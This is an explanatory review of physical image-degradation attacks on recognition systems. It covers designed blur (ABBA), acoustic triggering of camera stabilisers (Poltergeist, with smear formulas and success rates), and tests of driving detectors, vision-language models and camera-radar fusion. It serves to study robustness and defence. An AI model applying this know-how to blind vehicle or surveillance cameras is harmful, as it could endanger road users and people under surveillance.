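# Physical image degradation attacks on recognition systems: surveillance, autonomous driving and misinformation

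## How a poor image leads to a wrong recognition

A physical degradation attack is a deliberate act in the physical world that degrades what a camera records, so that recognition software makes mistakes. The image may be blurred, or have streaks, stripes or a washed-out patch where an object should be. The software might be a driver-assistance system that brakes for obstacles, a surveillance system that looks for one face in a crowd, or a tool that helps a newsroom judge whether a photograph is genuine.

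Physical image degradation attacks are part of a larger field, the study of adversarial attacks on machine vision. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) traces that field to the discovery in 2013 that very small, deliberate changes to a digital image can make a neural network (software that learns its task from examples) give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Those changes were made directly to the image file, whereas a physical degradation attack interferes earlier, while the camera is still capturing the image.

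### From light to a decision

When a car approaches a stop sign at dusk, its camera's lens focuses light from the sign onto the sensor, a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. The sensor gathers light for a set exposure time and turns the amount in each cell into a number. The result is a RAW image, which, according to *ILLRAW* (2026), a processor still has to convert before it suits human viewing. Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row. A light that flickers fast enough brightens some rows but not others, which leaves stripes in the picture.

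The camera then processes the picture. Each cell usually sits under a coloured filter and measures one colour, so the processor estimates the missing colours from neighbouring cells. It also smooths away random grain and then sharpens the picture. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), sharpening offsets the softness left by the lens and the colour estimation. Smoothing strong enough to clean up a dusk picture can also wipe out the thin strokes of distant lettering.

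Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *SoK* that software often uses the finished picture to set the camera's exposure for later ones. A strong lamp in view can therefore darken the sign in the frames that follow.

The finished picture goes to an object detector, software that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score from 0 to 1. For the stop sign, the output might be a small rectangle, the label "stop sign" and a score of 0.93. The software drops any detection that scores below a set threshold, 0.5 for example. In a car, further software follows each object from frame to frame, plans a path and controls the brakes and steering. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) stress in *SoK*, a separate survey of attacks on self-driving cars, that each stage takes the output of the stage before it as correct. An early error can therefore affect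 how the car brakes.

In a surveillance system, detecting a person may set off an alert, or the software may crop the face and compare this probe image with a gallery, a database of known faces. It then returns a name or a list of candidates for a human to check.

### Degradation with and without an attacker

Image degradation means any loss of picture quality, and it can enter almost anywhere on this path. The IEEE (2025) standard for car cameras covers flare, dynamic range, contrast, noise, flicker, geometry, resolution and colour, all of which can go wrong. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) explains three common faults. Motion blur comes from movement between camera and scene during the exposure, defocus blur from objects outside the lens's focus distance, and noise from several steps between the arriving light and the final recorded number. Lens flare is stray light from a bright source that scatters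 inside the lens and washes out or streaks the image.

Much of the later evidence depends on exposure time, which affects how far a moving image smears. Suppose the image of the sign moves across the sensor at 300 pixels a second. It smears over three pixels during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, and over ten if the camera lengthens the exposure to a thirtieth of a second because the light is fading.

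Image degradation can cause recognition errors without an attacker. In *LOVON* (2025), a project on legged robots that search for named objects, blur from the robot's own gait made the detector miss its target in many frames while the robot ran, although the target stayed in view. An attack differs from natural degradation in intent, but the pixels may look the same.

The definition excludes two related kinds of interference. A printed pattern on a stop sign is a physical attack in the sense of Akhtar and colleagues, since the attacker needs no access to the digital image, but the camera still takes a clear picture of the altered sign. Blurring a video file on a laptop degrades the picture and can mislead software in much the same way, but it involves no physical act.

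Lens stickers are hard to classify as degradation. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) discusses them alongside lens scratches. A scratch affects the image only when bright light strikes it and causes a streak, which easily fits the definition of degradation. A translucent printed sticker adds the same pattern to every frame. Like a scratch, it acts on the camera, but its maker designs the pattern to mislead the software, as with a printed pattern on a sign. It is probably fairest to classify stickers by their effect, so that one that veils or smears the view counts as degradation and one that prints a faint false object into each frame does not. Similarly, a lamp that dazzles the lens degrades the image, whereas a projector that throws a phantom pedestrian onto the road creates a false object that the camera records sharply.

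### What blur does to an edge

A row of six pixels crosses the border between a dark background and a bright sign, with brightness values 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90. A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours (at the ends, the row is assumed to continue with the same value). The row becomes 0, 0, 30, 60, 90, 90. Away from the border, the sign is as bright and the background as dark as before, but the largest step between neighbours has fallen from 90 to 30.

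Many detectors begin with small filters that respond to such steps. The simplest one subtracts each pixel from its neighbour on the right. On the sharp row it gives 0, 0, 90, 0, 0, and on the blurred row 0, 30, 30, 30, 0. The total change is the same, but it is spread over three places. Later stages of the network combine many of these responses to identify shapes. When enough of the responses are weak or misplaced, the combination no longer resembles the sharp signs and cars in the training pictures.

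*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrated the effect by adding blur to road pictures with photo-editing software. YOLO V3, a widely used detector at the time, gave a car a confidence score of 0.997 in the clear picture and 0.919 after slight horizontal blur. At medium blur it detected nothing. Because 0.919 is still a confident detection, the score gave little warning of this failure. Ji, Cheng and colleagues hypothesised that blur damages the outline and colour from which the network extracts its features. They showed only a handful of pictures, which they considered representative. The weakness seems to have outlasted YOLO V3, since *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, includes a special rule for objects that briefly fall below the detection threshold because of motion blur or a change of light.

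### Which losses software can undo

Some blur can be reversed. Suppose a technician knows that each blurred value is the average of three neighboring pixels and that the original row began with two zeros. Multiplying a blurred value by three gives the sum of three original pixels, and subtracting the two already known leaves the third. A blurred value of 30 gives 3 × 30 − 0 − 0 = 90, and the next value, 60, gives 3 × 60 − 0 − 90 = 90. Repeating this along the row recovers the original exactly.

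If the sensor records that 30 as 31, the same procedure returns 0, 0, 0, 93, 87, 90, and on a longer row the sequence 93, 87, 90 would keep repeating. The error of 1 has become a recurring error of 3. *Real-time Blind Deblurring Based on Lightweight Deep-Wiener-Network* (2022) explains that, in general, directly inverting a blur amplifies fine-grained noise until the picture is useless. The classical remedy, the Wiener filter, inverts the blur for coarse structure but only weakly for fine detail, where noise outweighs signal.

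*Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes the conditions for cleanly reversing a blur as strong. The blur must be known, there must be no noise, and the blur must not suppress any frequency, meaning any spacing of repeated light and dark. The three-pixel average fails the last condition because it turns a row of thin stripes (90, 0, 0, 90, 0, 0, ...) into a uniform row of 30s. This is why the technician needed to know how the row began, and why even a known, noiseless blur is only nearly reversible. The software in a moving car isn't given a description of the blur.

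Shrinking an image does more harm. If a camera or a program replaces each group of three pixels with their average, then 90, 0, 0 and 0, 90, 0 and 30, 30, 30 all become 30, and the original values can't be recovered from that number alone. *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (2026) treats this problem in medical scans, with test images that keep one value for every block of sixteen pixels. Overexposure also erases differences between pixels. If a sensor's maximum value is 255, it records 255 for a brightness of 300 and for one of 600, so any lettering that was visible only through that difference is lost from that frame.

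Modern restoration software can turn a smudge into a crisp face, but some of the detail it adds is a guess. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) explains that when two different scenes produce the same image, the image cannot distinguish them, and "Depth, attention, or parameter count cannot restore uniqueness". The network therefore fills in the missing detail with something probable, based mostly on its training pictures. This is harmless in a holiday snapshot but can be serious when the face is a suspect's, because plausible eyes may not be that person's eyes.

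More measurements do help. *Multiscale Super Resolution without Image Priors* (Fu, Litterio and colleagues, 2026) combined many slightly shifted pictures taken at three coarse pixel sizes, 17, 18 and 19 times the width of a fine pixel. It recovered the fine detail without guessing from training data, because each pixel size preserved detail that another blurred away. A car's camera also takes many pictures from changing distances, but it is unclear how much of this benefit carries over to the road, where the scene moves, the light changes, and an attacker may spoil every frame in the same way.

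### What the attacker knows, reaches and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full design of the target model, including the parameters it learned in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's inner workings. Akhtar and colleagues apply the term "black-box" both to attackers who can query the model and read its answers and to attackers who have no access to it. Ji and colleagues assume a relatively well-placed attacker, who knows nothing of the detector's design but can read its confidence scores and study a camera of the same make as the victim's. A black-box result therefore does not mean that a passer-by could repeat the attack.

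How close an attacker can get to the camera matters at least as much as what they know about the recognition system. One study, by He and colleagues, assumes an attacker who is alone with the camera once, for about as long as a car is parked or in for servicing. Other attackers need access only to the scene, for example to set up a lamp near a sign. Some need access to neither, and send light or sound at the camera from a distance. Kühr and colleagues used a car-industry security standard to rate fifteen published attacks on the lens and sensor stage, and put five at low risk, four at medium and six at high. The low-rated attacks worked only within a metre of the camera, while most of the high-rated ones were black-box and worked from several metres away. The ratings are judgements based on reading the papers, without repeating the attacks on the road.

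A physical degradation attack can aim for one of three results. Hiding makes the software miss a real object, as with the car that vanished at medium blur. Creating makes it report an object that is absent. In one test picture, slight blur led YOLO V3 to report a person in an empty area with a score of 0.902. Altering makes it mistake one object for another. Ji and colleagues show a car that scored 0.979 as a car in the clear picture and 0.99 as a bus after slight vertical blur. A higher threshold would not have caught that mistake, because the wrong label scored higher than the right one had. In face recognition, a false negative is a failure to match the right person, and a false positive is a match to the wrong one.

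### A fooled frame and a fooled car

Researchers usually report a frame-level success rate, the share of single images on which an attack works. System-level success is harder to achieve, because the attack must change what the whole system does, such as making a car fail to stop. The two rates can differ widely because a car loses only a fraction of a second when it misses one frame, and tracking software exists partly to fill such gaps. *Albireo*, for example, retains a recent high-confidence detection for up to two missed frames in a row.

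In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether failing to detect a stop sign leads a car to run it. They used printed patterns on the signs rather than degraded images, but the same reasoning applies. They filmed the doctored signs from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often four detectors missed them, and fed those miss rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The best attack had a frame-level success rate of 71.2 per cent, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour. The misses came mostly at long range. At 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles an hour has to brake, one detector still found the doctored sign in 90.4 per cent of frames.

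The 71.2 per cent miss rate also overstates the attack's effect, because the untouched sign had a miss rate of 66.4 per cent when calculated the same way. Both figures are averages over nine distance bands, and YOLO v2 detected almost no stop signs beyond 20 metres. Its detection rate there was 0 per cent for the untouched sign and never above 0.1 per cent for the doctored one. Without a clean baseline, a frame-level figure can make an attack look far stronger than it is.

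The simulation has a weakness too, because it dropped detections at random, at the measured rate. If each frame has a separate 70 per cent chance of failing, ten frames in a row will all fail only about 3 per cent of the time, and a tracker can cope. But a scratched lens or a lasting blur can spoil ten frames in a row, leaving the tracker with no detections to work with. Wang and colleagues themselves found that attacks designed around the braking distance raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 per cent. The figure of zero therefore applies to the attacks as first published, and does not show that cars are safe.

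Their detectors are old, but the gap still shapes the research. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) noted a lack of research on why some model errors do not cause system failures. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason for closed-loop tests on real hardware, where the vehicle's reaction changes what the camera records next. Simulations have also moved towards measuring driving outcomes. *AD²* (2026) multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions, so a system that completes 80 per cent of its route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 40.

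### What each kind of evidence can answer

Only 15 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed included any real-world testing. The rest used stored pictures or simulated roads.

Software simulations of blur and bad weather can measure how quickly recognition fails as a picture gets worse, because the experimenter changes only the picture. Experiments with sound, altered lenses and interfering light can test whether anybody could produce the same damage through a real lens. Measurements on commercial cars can then test whether a finished product, with its tracking and any other sensors, does something dangerous. Crash investigations begin with a real failure, and it is difficult to establish whether glare or fog caused it or was merely present. Controlled tests of face recognition use people whose identity the testers already know, so they can measure the rates of false positives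 and false negatives at each level of image quality. Case reports from surveillance and misinformation can establish that a particular harm happened and how, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because nobody counts the cases that went unnoticed.

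## Software simulations of blur and bad weather

Software simulation is the cheapest way to study image degradation. Experimenters take labelled photographs, add blur or fog in code, rerun the recognition software and count the new mistakes. Anyone with the same files can repeat the test exactly, and one team can run it thousands of times.

Simulation experiments can test how well recognition copes with degradation that nobody has aimed at it, such as a random smear or fog, or with the worst degradation an adversary could choose. A detector can do well on the first test and badly on the second, because a random blur is unlikely to expose the particular weakness that an adversary would search for.

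### Random degradation

In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which set the pattern for later corruption benchmarks. It applies fifteen kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity, to test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in which each picture has one label. Other researchers soon did the same to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a box around each object, to test object detectors.

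Severity levels are not comparable across programs. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each level changes a picture, using a score in decibels that is higher when the damaged picture is closer to the original. Two common programs offer a "Gaussian blur" with levels 1 to 5. At level 1, the first leaves the picture untouched, while the second brings it down to 27.5 decibels. At level 3, the scores are 27.4 and 22.9. A claim that a detector "survives level 3 blur" therefore means little unless the reader knows which program produced the blur.

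The amount of change to the pixels also does not predict the harm. Becker and colleagues found that the mildest fog (13.9 decibels) alters a picture more than the strongest motion blur (18.5 decibels, where a lower figure means more change). Yet recognition software usually performs better in fog. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested four programs that outline camouflaged objects, all of which kept about 97 per cent of their clean score in fog. Under motion blur, one of them lost 25.2 per cent. Fog lowers the contrast of an edge without moving it, whereas blur spreads the edge over several pixels, as in the row of six pixels above.

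Newer detectors have the same problem that Ji and colleagues showed in YOLO V3. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, which has a different architecture, on increasingly degraded COCO images. All four lost accuracy steadily and in much the same way.

Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), however, found large differences between detectors in *Robust Onion*. They tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a user names in words. They pixelated COCO pictures by shrinking and re-enlarging them, then compared mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100. GLIP-T and YOLO-World v2-X scored almost the same on clean pictures, 46.6 and 46.7, but on pixelated ones GLIP-T scored 26.2 and YOLO-World 9.6.

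Pathak and colleagues trace most of these differences to the backbone, the part of the network that first turns the picture into features. Large transformer backbones, which relate distant parts of a picture, held up better than convolutional ones, which use small sliding filters. The amount of training data mattered much less, and describing the object in words did little to recover what the blur had removed. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result from 84 models that match pictures with text, in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

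Pixelation impaired the detection of objects at least 96 pixels across far less than that of objects 32 pixels or smaller. Stop signs were among the easiest COCO objects to detect in pixelated pictures, but people probably photograph them from close up, and a sign that a car has to recognise from 40 metres away appears much smaller in the image.

### Answers that do not depend on the picture

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in text, and researchers have begun to build driving systems around them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven such models under 133 combinations of corruption and strength. On MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, a severe change in brightness lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Mild glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels to imitate frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points, although the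 picture looks much less damaged. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from operations that resize or warp the picture.

Saxena and colleagues also removed the pictures. The models' scores fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. A model that needs the picture for few of its correct answers will look robust to blur even if it handles blurred pictures poorly. One small model did slightly better on MMMU-Pro with corrupted pictures than with clean ones. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, but found damage to their internal image features that did not show in their answers.

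Vision-language models can answer some driving questions correctly without a usable image, which is the central problem in DriveBench, a test of such models. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on images with fifteen corruptions, including fog, rain, motion blur and camera failure, and then on completely black images. When asked whether a particular road user was turning left, turning right or going ahead, GPT-4o answered 59.0 per cent of questions correctly with clean images and 59.5 per cent with black ones. Random choice would give about 33 per cent.

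The wording of the questions seems to explain this. They identified the road user by camera and by position in the frame, and an object at the left edge of the front camera's view is more likely to be doing some things than others. Some models also tended to repeat one answer. LLaVA-1.5 replied "going ahead" under every corruption, which would usually have been right for the original questions about the car's own next move, where about 79 per cent of the answers were "going straight". Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions for this reason.

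Human volunteers also answered the questions, as a check that the corruptions really hid something. Their scores on questions about the car's next move fell from 69.5 with clean pictures to 54.1 with corrupted ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o's smaller drop does not show that it was more robust, because it was largely ignoring the pictures, while the humans were using them. The largest Qwen2-VL model did use the pictures, and its score on the road-user questions fell from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent when they were blacked out.

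When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image corruption in their questions, accuracy mostly went down. LLaVA-NeXT lost about 20 points, partly because it began to reply that it could not determine the answer from such an image. That reply is marked wrong on a multiple-choice test, but in a car it would be far more useful than a confident made-up answer. The models rarely mentioned the corruption when the question did not.

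The corruption could also supply a false clue. In one motion-blurred example, GPT-4o correctly described the car as driving fast, apparently because of the blur. An attacker who blurred a stationary car's camera might get the same answer, which would then be wrong, though the study did not test this.

All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, ran the same kind of test on five newer models, including Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-1.5. They simulated glare, fog, motion blur and partial blockage of the lens. They chose models small enough to plausibly run in a car, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

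No model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points under any corruption on questions from French driving theory tests, where knowing the rules of the road helps a lot. The corruptions did more damage on questions about what was in a street scene. Simulated glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent, and a partly blocked lens cut Alpamayo's from 50.0 to 43.6 per cent.

Qwen's confidence did not fall with its accuracy. Mammen and colleagues report that the average gap between the two widened from 49.5 points on clean pictures to 63.4 under glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, as such large gaps suggest, its average confidence was about 92 per cent on clean pictures and 93 per cent under glare, so a car that used the model's confidence to decide when to slow down would have received no warning.

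They also tried a remedy that uses the model's own attention to emphasise the relevant parts of the picture before it answers. On the street-scene questions, this raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7.3 points under motion blur and by 8.0 points on clean pictures, so it seems to be a general improvement rather than a specific fix for blur. LLaVA-OneVision did slightly worse with it.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests driving somewhat more directly than question-answering benchmarks do, because it scores the path that a vision-language model plans. With clean images, 0.59 per cent of the planned paths led to a collision within three seconds. The rate rose to 0.94 per cent in severe simulated fog and 1.14 per cent in severe simulated darkness. These rates are low, but the rate in darkness was nearly double that for clean images.

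### Blur that an adversary designs

In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) studied how much harm a deliberately designed blur could do. Their attack, ABBA, starts from a stored photograph and a classifier, software that gives a whole picture one label. The attacker knows the classifier's inner workings.

Any blur of this kind replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels around it. The list of weights is the blur kernel. If x_q is the old value of a neighbouring pixel q and k_pq is the weight it gets, the new value of pixel p is

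y_p = Σ_q k_pq · x_q, where the weights k_pq add up to 1.

The simple blur of the six-pixel row used the same kernel everywhere, with a weight of one third for each of three pixels. ABBA's basic version gives every pixel its own kernel. For example, the first bright pixel in that row has the neighbourhood 0, 90, 90, and the simple blur turns it into 60. Weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 turn it into 81, and weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 turn it into 54. The attacker can therefore make each pixel along an edge brighter or darker than the simple blur would, independently of the others.

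To choose the weights, the attack calculates how a small change in each one would affect the classifier's error, shifts them all in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this until the label is wrong or it runs out of attempts. To limit the damage to the picture, a pixel's own weight must stay the largest in its kernel, and only a set number of other pixels may contribute. This version fooled Inception v3, a widely used classifier of the time, on 89.2 per cent of pictures, but the results look grainy instead of blurred because neighbouring pixels move in unrelated ways.

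The full version of ABBA adds a constraint that makes the blur look natural. A separate program splits the picture into the main object and the background. The attack makes copies of each part shifted along its own straight line, up to a maximum distance, much as an object moves while a camera's shutter is open. It then blends the copies using weights, which must be the same for every pixel in the object and the same for every pixel in the background. The attacker can still tune the two directions of movement and the two sets of weights, but can no longer adjust pixels one by one. The success rate on Inception v3 fell to 65.6 per cent.

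Ordinary blur succeeded far less often. At a comparable setting, Gaussian blur fooled Inception v3 on 34.7 per cent of pictures and defocus blur on 30.0 per cent. In a separate comparison, Guo and colleagues let the attacker choose the direction of movement but kept all the blending weights equal, as in blur from steady motion. This "normal" motion blur succeeded on 36.4 per cent of pictures, against 65.3 per cent for ABBA in the same test. Most of ABBA's advantage therefore came from its unequal weights.

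Much of ABBA's advantage disappeared when the target model changed. Images it had tuned against Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 only 31.2 per cent of the time, compared with 22.7 per cent for plain Gaussian blur, so the tuning gives a modest benefit to an attacker who does not know the model. Against a version of Inception v3 trained to resist noise-like attacks, ABBA succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and Gaussian blur 23.6 per cent, so that training offered little protection against designed blur.

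One defence is to remove the blur before recognition. Guo and colleagues used DeblurGANv2, a neural network trained to remove ordinary motion blur, and then retrained it on pictures blurred by ABBA. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each blur caused Inception v3 to misclassify.

| | No deblurring | Original deblurring | After retraining on ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 65.3 | 31.4 | 22.9 |
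| Normal motion blur | 36.4 | 15.2 | 26.4 |

Even without retraining, the deblurring software halved ABBA's success rate. Retraining reduced it further but also removed much of the protection against normal blur, which cameras encounter most days. A defender would presumably want to train on both kinds of blur. The test favored the defender in one respect, because the attacker tuned the blur against the classifier without adapting it to the deblurring step.

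The attack may be better used to train the classifier itself. When Guo and colleagues added 200,000 ABBA-blurred pictures to another classifier's training set, its error rate on ImageNet-C's randomly motion-blurred pictures fell from 73.0 to 53.2 per cent.

These classifiers all predate 2018, so their success rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The 2026 results show that recognition systems are still sensitive to ordinary motion blur, but it is less clear how much more a blur designed as an attack would reduce their accuracy.

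### Blurred cameras with working radar

Many cars have radar as well as cameras. Radar measures distance and speed directly, and neither fog nor a smeared camera lens affects it much, so it might compensate when the camera's images are poor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, using nuScenes, a public collection of real drives with matching camera and radar recordings. They degraded the front camera's images and left the radar data intact.

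They used five fusion models from 2023 or earlier, which combine data from the two sensors. RADIANT and CRN detect objects and locate them in three dimensions. RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each part of the scene.

Three of the eight simulated attacks are conventional blurs, which stand in for dust or dirt on the lens. Gaussian blur averages nearby pixels, median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and bilateral blur averages mainly pixels of similar brightness, so it tends to preserve edges. Four others are motion blurs (vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational), which imitate the effect of the sound attack by Ji and colleagues. The last distorts the image as an extra lens in front of the camera would.

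The table shows results at the strongest setting of each. For the two detectors, it gives the percentage of mean average precision lost, and for the three distance models, the average error as a multiple of the error on clean pictures.

| Degradation | RADIANT | CRN | RC-PDA | Cam&mmWave | DORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 25% | 25% | 2.3× | 5.2× | 2.0× |
| Median blur | 25% | 25% | 2.9× | 5.0× | 2.1× |
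| Bilateral blur | 21% | 21% | 2.4× | 2.8× | 1.7× |
| Vertical motion blur | 25% | 25% | 2.7× | 5.1× | 4.3× |
| Horizontal motion blur | 25% | 25% | 2.3× | 4.5× | 2.2× |
| Radial motion blur | 25% | 25% | 3.4× | 4.8× | 2.5× |
| Rotational motion blur | 25% | 24% | 2.9× | 4.4× | 4.5× |
| Lens distortion | 26% | 23% | 2.1× | 3.8× | 1.8× |

(RC-PDA has a second set of results in the study, with a larger error on clean pictures. Those errors grew by 1.7 to 2.8 times.)

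Quite different kinds of damage all lowered the detectors' scores by about a quarter at the strongest setting, and most came close to that at the middle setting. The most likely reason is that nuScenes cars carry six cameras and the experiment degraded only the front one. Once the front view is useless, stronger damage can't lower the score further, and the other five cameras keep it up. If so, "25 per cent" greatly understates the loss in detecting objects straight ahead, which a car is most likely to hit. Bilateral blur, which preserves edges, did the least harm to both detectors.

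The distance models vary much more. The weakest vertical blur raised the error by 251 per cent for Cam&mmWave, the figure Zhou and colleagues stress, but by 104 per cent for DORN and 48 per cent for RC-PDA.

Radar did not make up for the degraded camera images, in large part because of how the models are designed. A typical fusion detector first proposes objects from the camera image, then attaches radar readings to those proposals and discards the rest. If blur removes the proposal for a parked lorry, the detector discards the lorry's radar echo, however clear it is.

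The reverse experiment supports this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues kept the pictures clean and deleted 70 per cent of the radar points, detection scores fell by less than 3 per cent. Adding false radar points or large distance errors lowered scores only a little more, with the largest drop about 8 per cent, for CRN. The small drops probably mean that the models relied little on radar in the first place, rather than that they are robust.

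Zhou and colleagues did not compare each model with a camera-only version, so the radar may have prevented even worse losses. The proposed improvements, such as continually estimating how far to trust each sensor and switching to radar when the camera fails, are so far only suggestions. Zhou and colleagues call the blurs attacks, but they did not tune any of them to the models, so the results are closer to a corruption benchmark than to ABBA. An adversary who tuned the blur might do more damage with a weaker blur.

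### From stored pictures to real cameras

Every blur in these studies is applied to a finished picture, whereas real blur forms while the sensor is still gathering light, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose a headlight is ten times as bright as the sensor can record, so the stored picture shows it as 255, the maximum. If the camera moves during the exposure and the light spreads over ten pixels, each still receives enough to record 255, and the result is a solid white streak. Software that blurs the stored picture spreads the 255 over ten pixels and gives each about 25, which produces a faint smudge. Simulated motion blur may therefore be too mild in night scenes with bright lamps.

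Simulated blur can also be too uniform. The motion blur that Mammen and colleagues used smears the whole picture sideways equally, whereas a camera that shifts sideways smears a nearby pedestrian more than a distant building. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector may withstand synthetic Gaussian blur and still fail under real motion blur or poor focus that looks much the same to a person. When they simulated faults in the camera's hardware and processing, detectors sometimes failed abruptly, in ways that the standard corruptions did not reproduce.

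Pathak and colleagues compared the internal features of one detector on synthetically degraded pictures and on real driving photographs taken in poor conditions, and found similar patterns of disruption. This is some evidence for using synthetic blur to study why detectors fail, but not for using it to predict how often they will fail on a given road.

The harder problem with designed blur is whether anyone could produce it. ABBA's unequal weights correspond to an object that changes speed along its path during a single exposure, which Guo and colleagues accept nobody can control in the real world. They made a physical version with equal weights and a single straight camera movement, and tested it on 70 cars in a driving simulator. The software blur had fooled Inception v3 on 97.6 per cent of the cars, and moving the simulated camera along the calculated path fooled it on 85.3 per cent. On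 three other classifiers, the success rate fell from between 83 and 90 per cent with the software blur to between 10 and 15 per cent with the camera movement.

They also photographed a cup with a mobile phone while moving the phone in the calculated direction, and Inception v3 mislabelled the photo. They describe this test as preliminary, and they adjusted the distance by hand. In both trials the experimenters moved the camera themselves, whereas a roadside attacker would have to find a way to shake a car's camera remotely.

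## Experiments in which sound blurs the camera's image

Sound can move a camera's image because many cameras contain an image stabiliser, which shifts the lens during the exposure. The stabiliser normally cancels the shake of a hand or a vehicle. In the Poltergeist experiments, Ji and colleagues used sound to trigger it when there was no shake to cancel.

A stabiliser measures the camera's movement with tiny motion sensors: accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Each contains a mass on springs that shifts when the camera moves, and the sensor converts this shift into a number. If the number corresponds to a movement to the left, the stabiliser moves the lens or the image sensor to compensate, which keeps the picture sharp.

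The mass vibrates most strongly at one natural pitch, and a sound at that pitch sets it swinging even when the camera is still. The vibration is much faster than real camera movement, but the electronics read the mass only at intervals. If the mass completes almost a whole number of swings between readings, it is at nearly the same point in its swing at each reading. The sensor's output then looks like a slow, steady movement, just as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film.

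The stabiliser corrects for this movement as if it were real. Since the camera is still, the correction moves the image across the sensor during the exposure, which blurs the picture and causes the detector to make mistakes.

### Three blurs and the exposure time

Ji and colleagues modelled three kinds of blur. A false acceleration sideways or up and down causes linear blur, in which every pixel moves the same distance in the same direction. A false acceleration towards or away from the scene causes radial blur, in which pixels move towards or away from the centre of the picture, and those near the edge move furthest. A false roll, as if the camera were being turned like a steering wheel, causes rotational blur, in which pixels move along arcs around a centre.

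For rotational blur, the angle of the smear is

β = ω · T

where ω is the false speed of rotation in radians per second and T is the exposure time in seconds. A pixel at distance r from the centre of rotation smears over r · β pixels.

When Ji and colleagues measured the effect of distance, they aimed for a false rotation reading of 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second. At dusk, a camera might expose for 1/30 of a second. At that rotation rate, a pixel 500 pixels from the centre would smear over 500 × 0.5 × 1/30, or about 8 pixels, enough to spoil the outline of a distant sign. In sunshine, the same camera might expose for 1/1000 of a second, and the smear would be 0.25 pixels, too small to notice. Bright daylight therefore limits the attack, however well the attacker chooses the sound.

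For linear blur, the length of the smear is

L = (f / 2u) · a · T²

where a is the false acceleration, u the distance to the object and f the focal length, which fixes how large the object appears in the picture. The exposure time is squared here, so halving it cuts the smear to a quarter. Distance matters too. With a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, an object 20 metres away and a false acceleration about equal to gravity, the smear is only 0.28 pixels even at 1/30 of a second. A smear of 15 pixels, the length that Ji and colleagues use to illustrate linear blur, would take a false acceleration of about 55 times gravity.

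A false pan or tilt of the camera would blur the whole picture far more easily than a false shift in its position, because the effect of rotation does not shrink with distance. Ji and colleagues left pan and tilt out of their model because they bring in parts of the scene that a stored picture does not contain. Some of the linear blurs they simulated are therefore probably harder to produce by the method they describe than their results suggest.

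### Simulated attacks on stored pictures

Ji and colleagues first applied their blur formulas to 400 stored pictures from two collections of driving scenes. They tested five detectors: YOLO V3, V4 and V5, Faster R-CNN, and the detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Their program blurred a picture, used the detector's confidence scores to choose a better blur, and repeated the process. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the five detectors and both collections.

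| Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hide a chosen object | 100% |
| Create an object of any class | 69.5% to 97.9% |
| Create an object of one chosen class | 16.6% to 46.2% |
| Alter an object into any other class | 67.0% to 99.6% |
| Alter an object into one chosen class | 16.6% to 34.1% |

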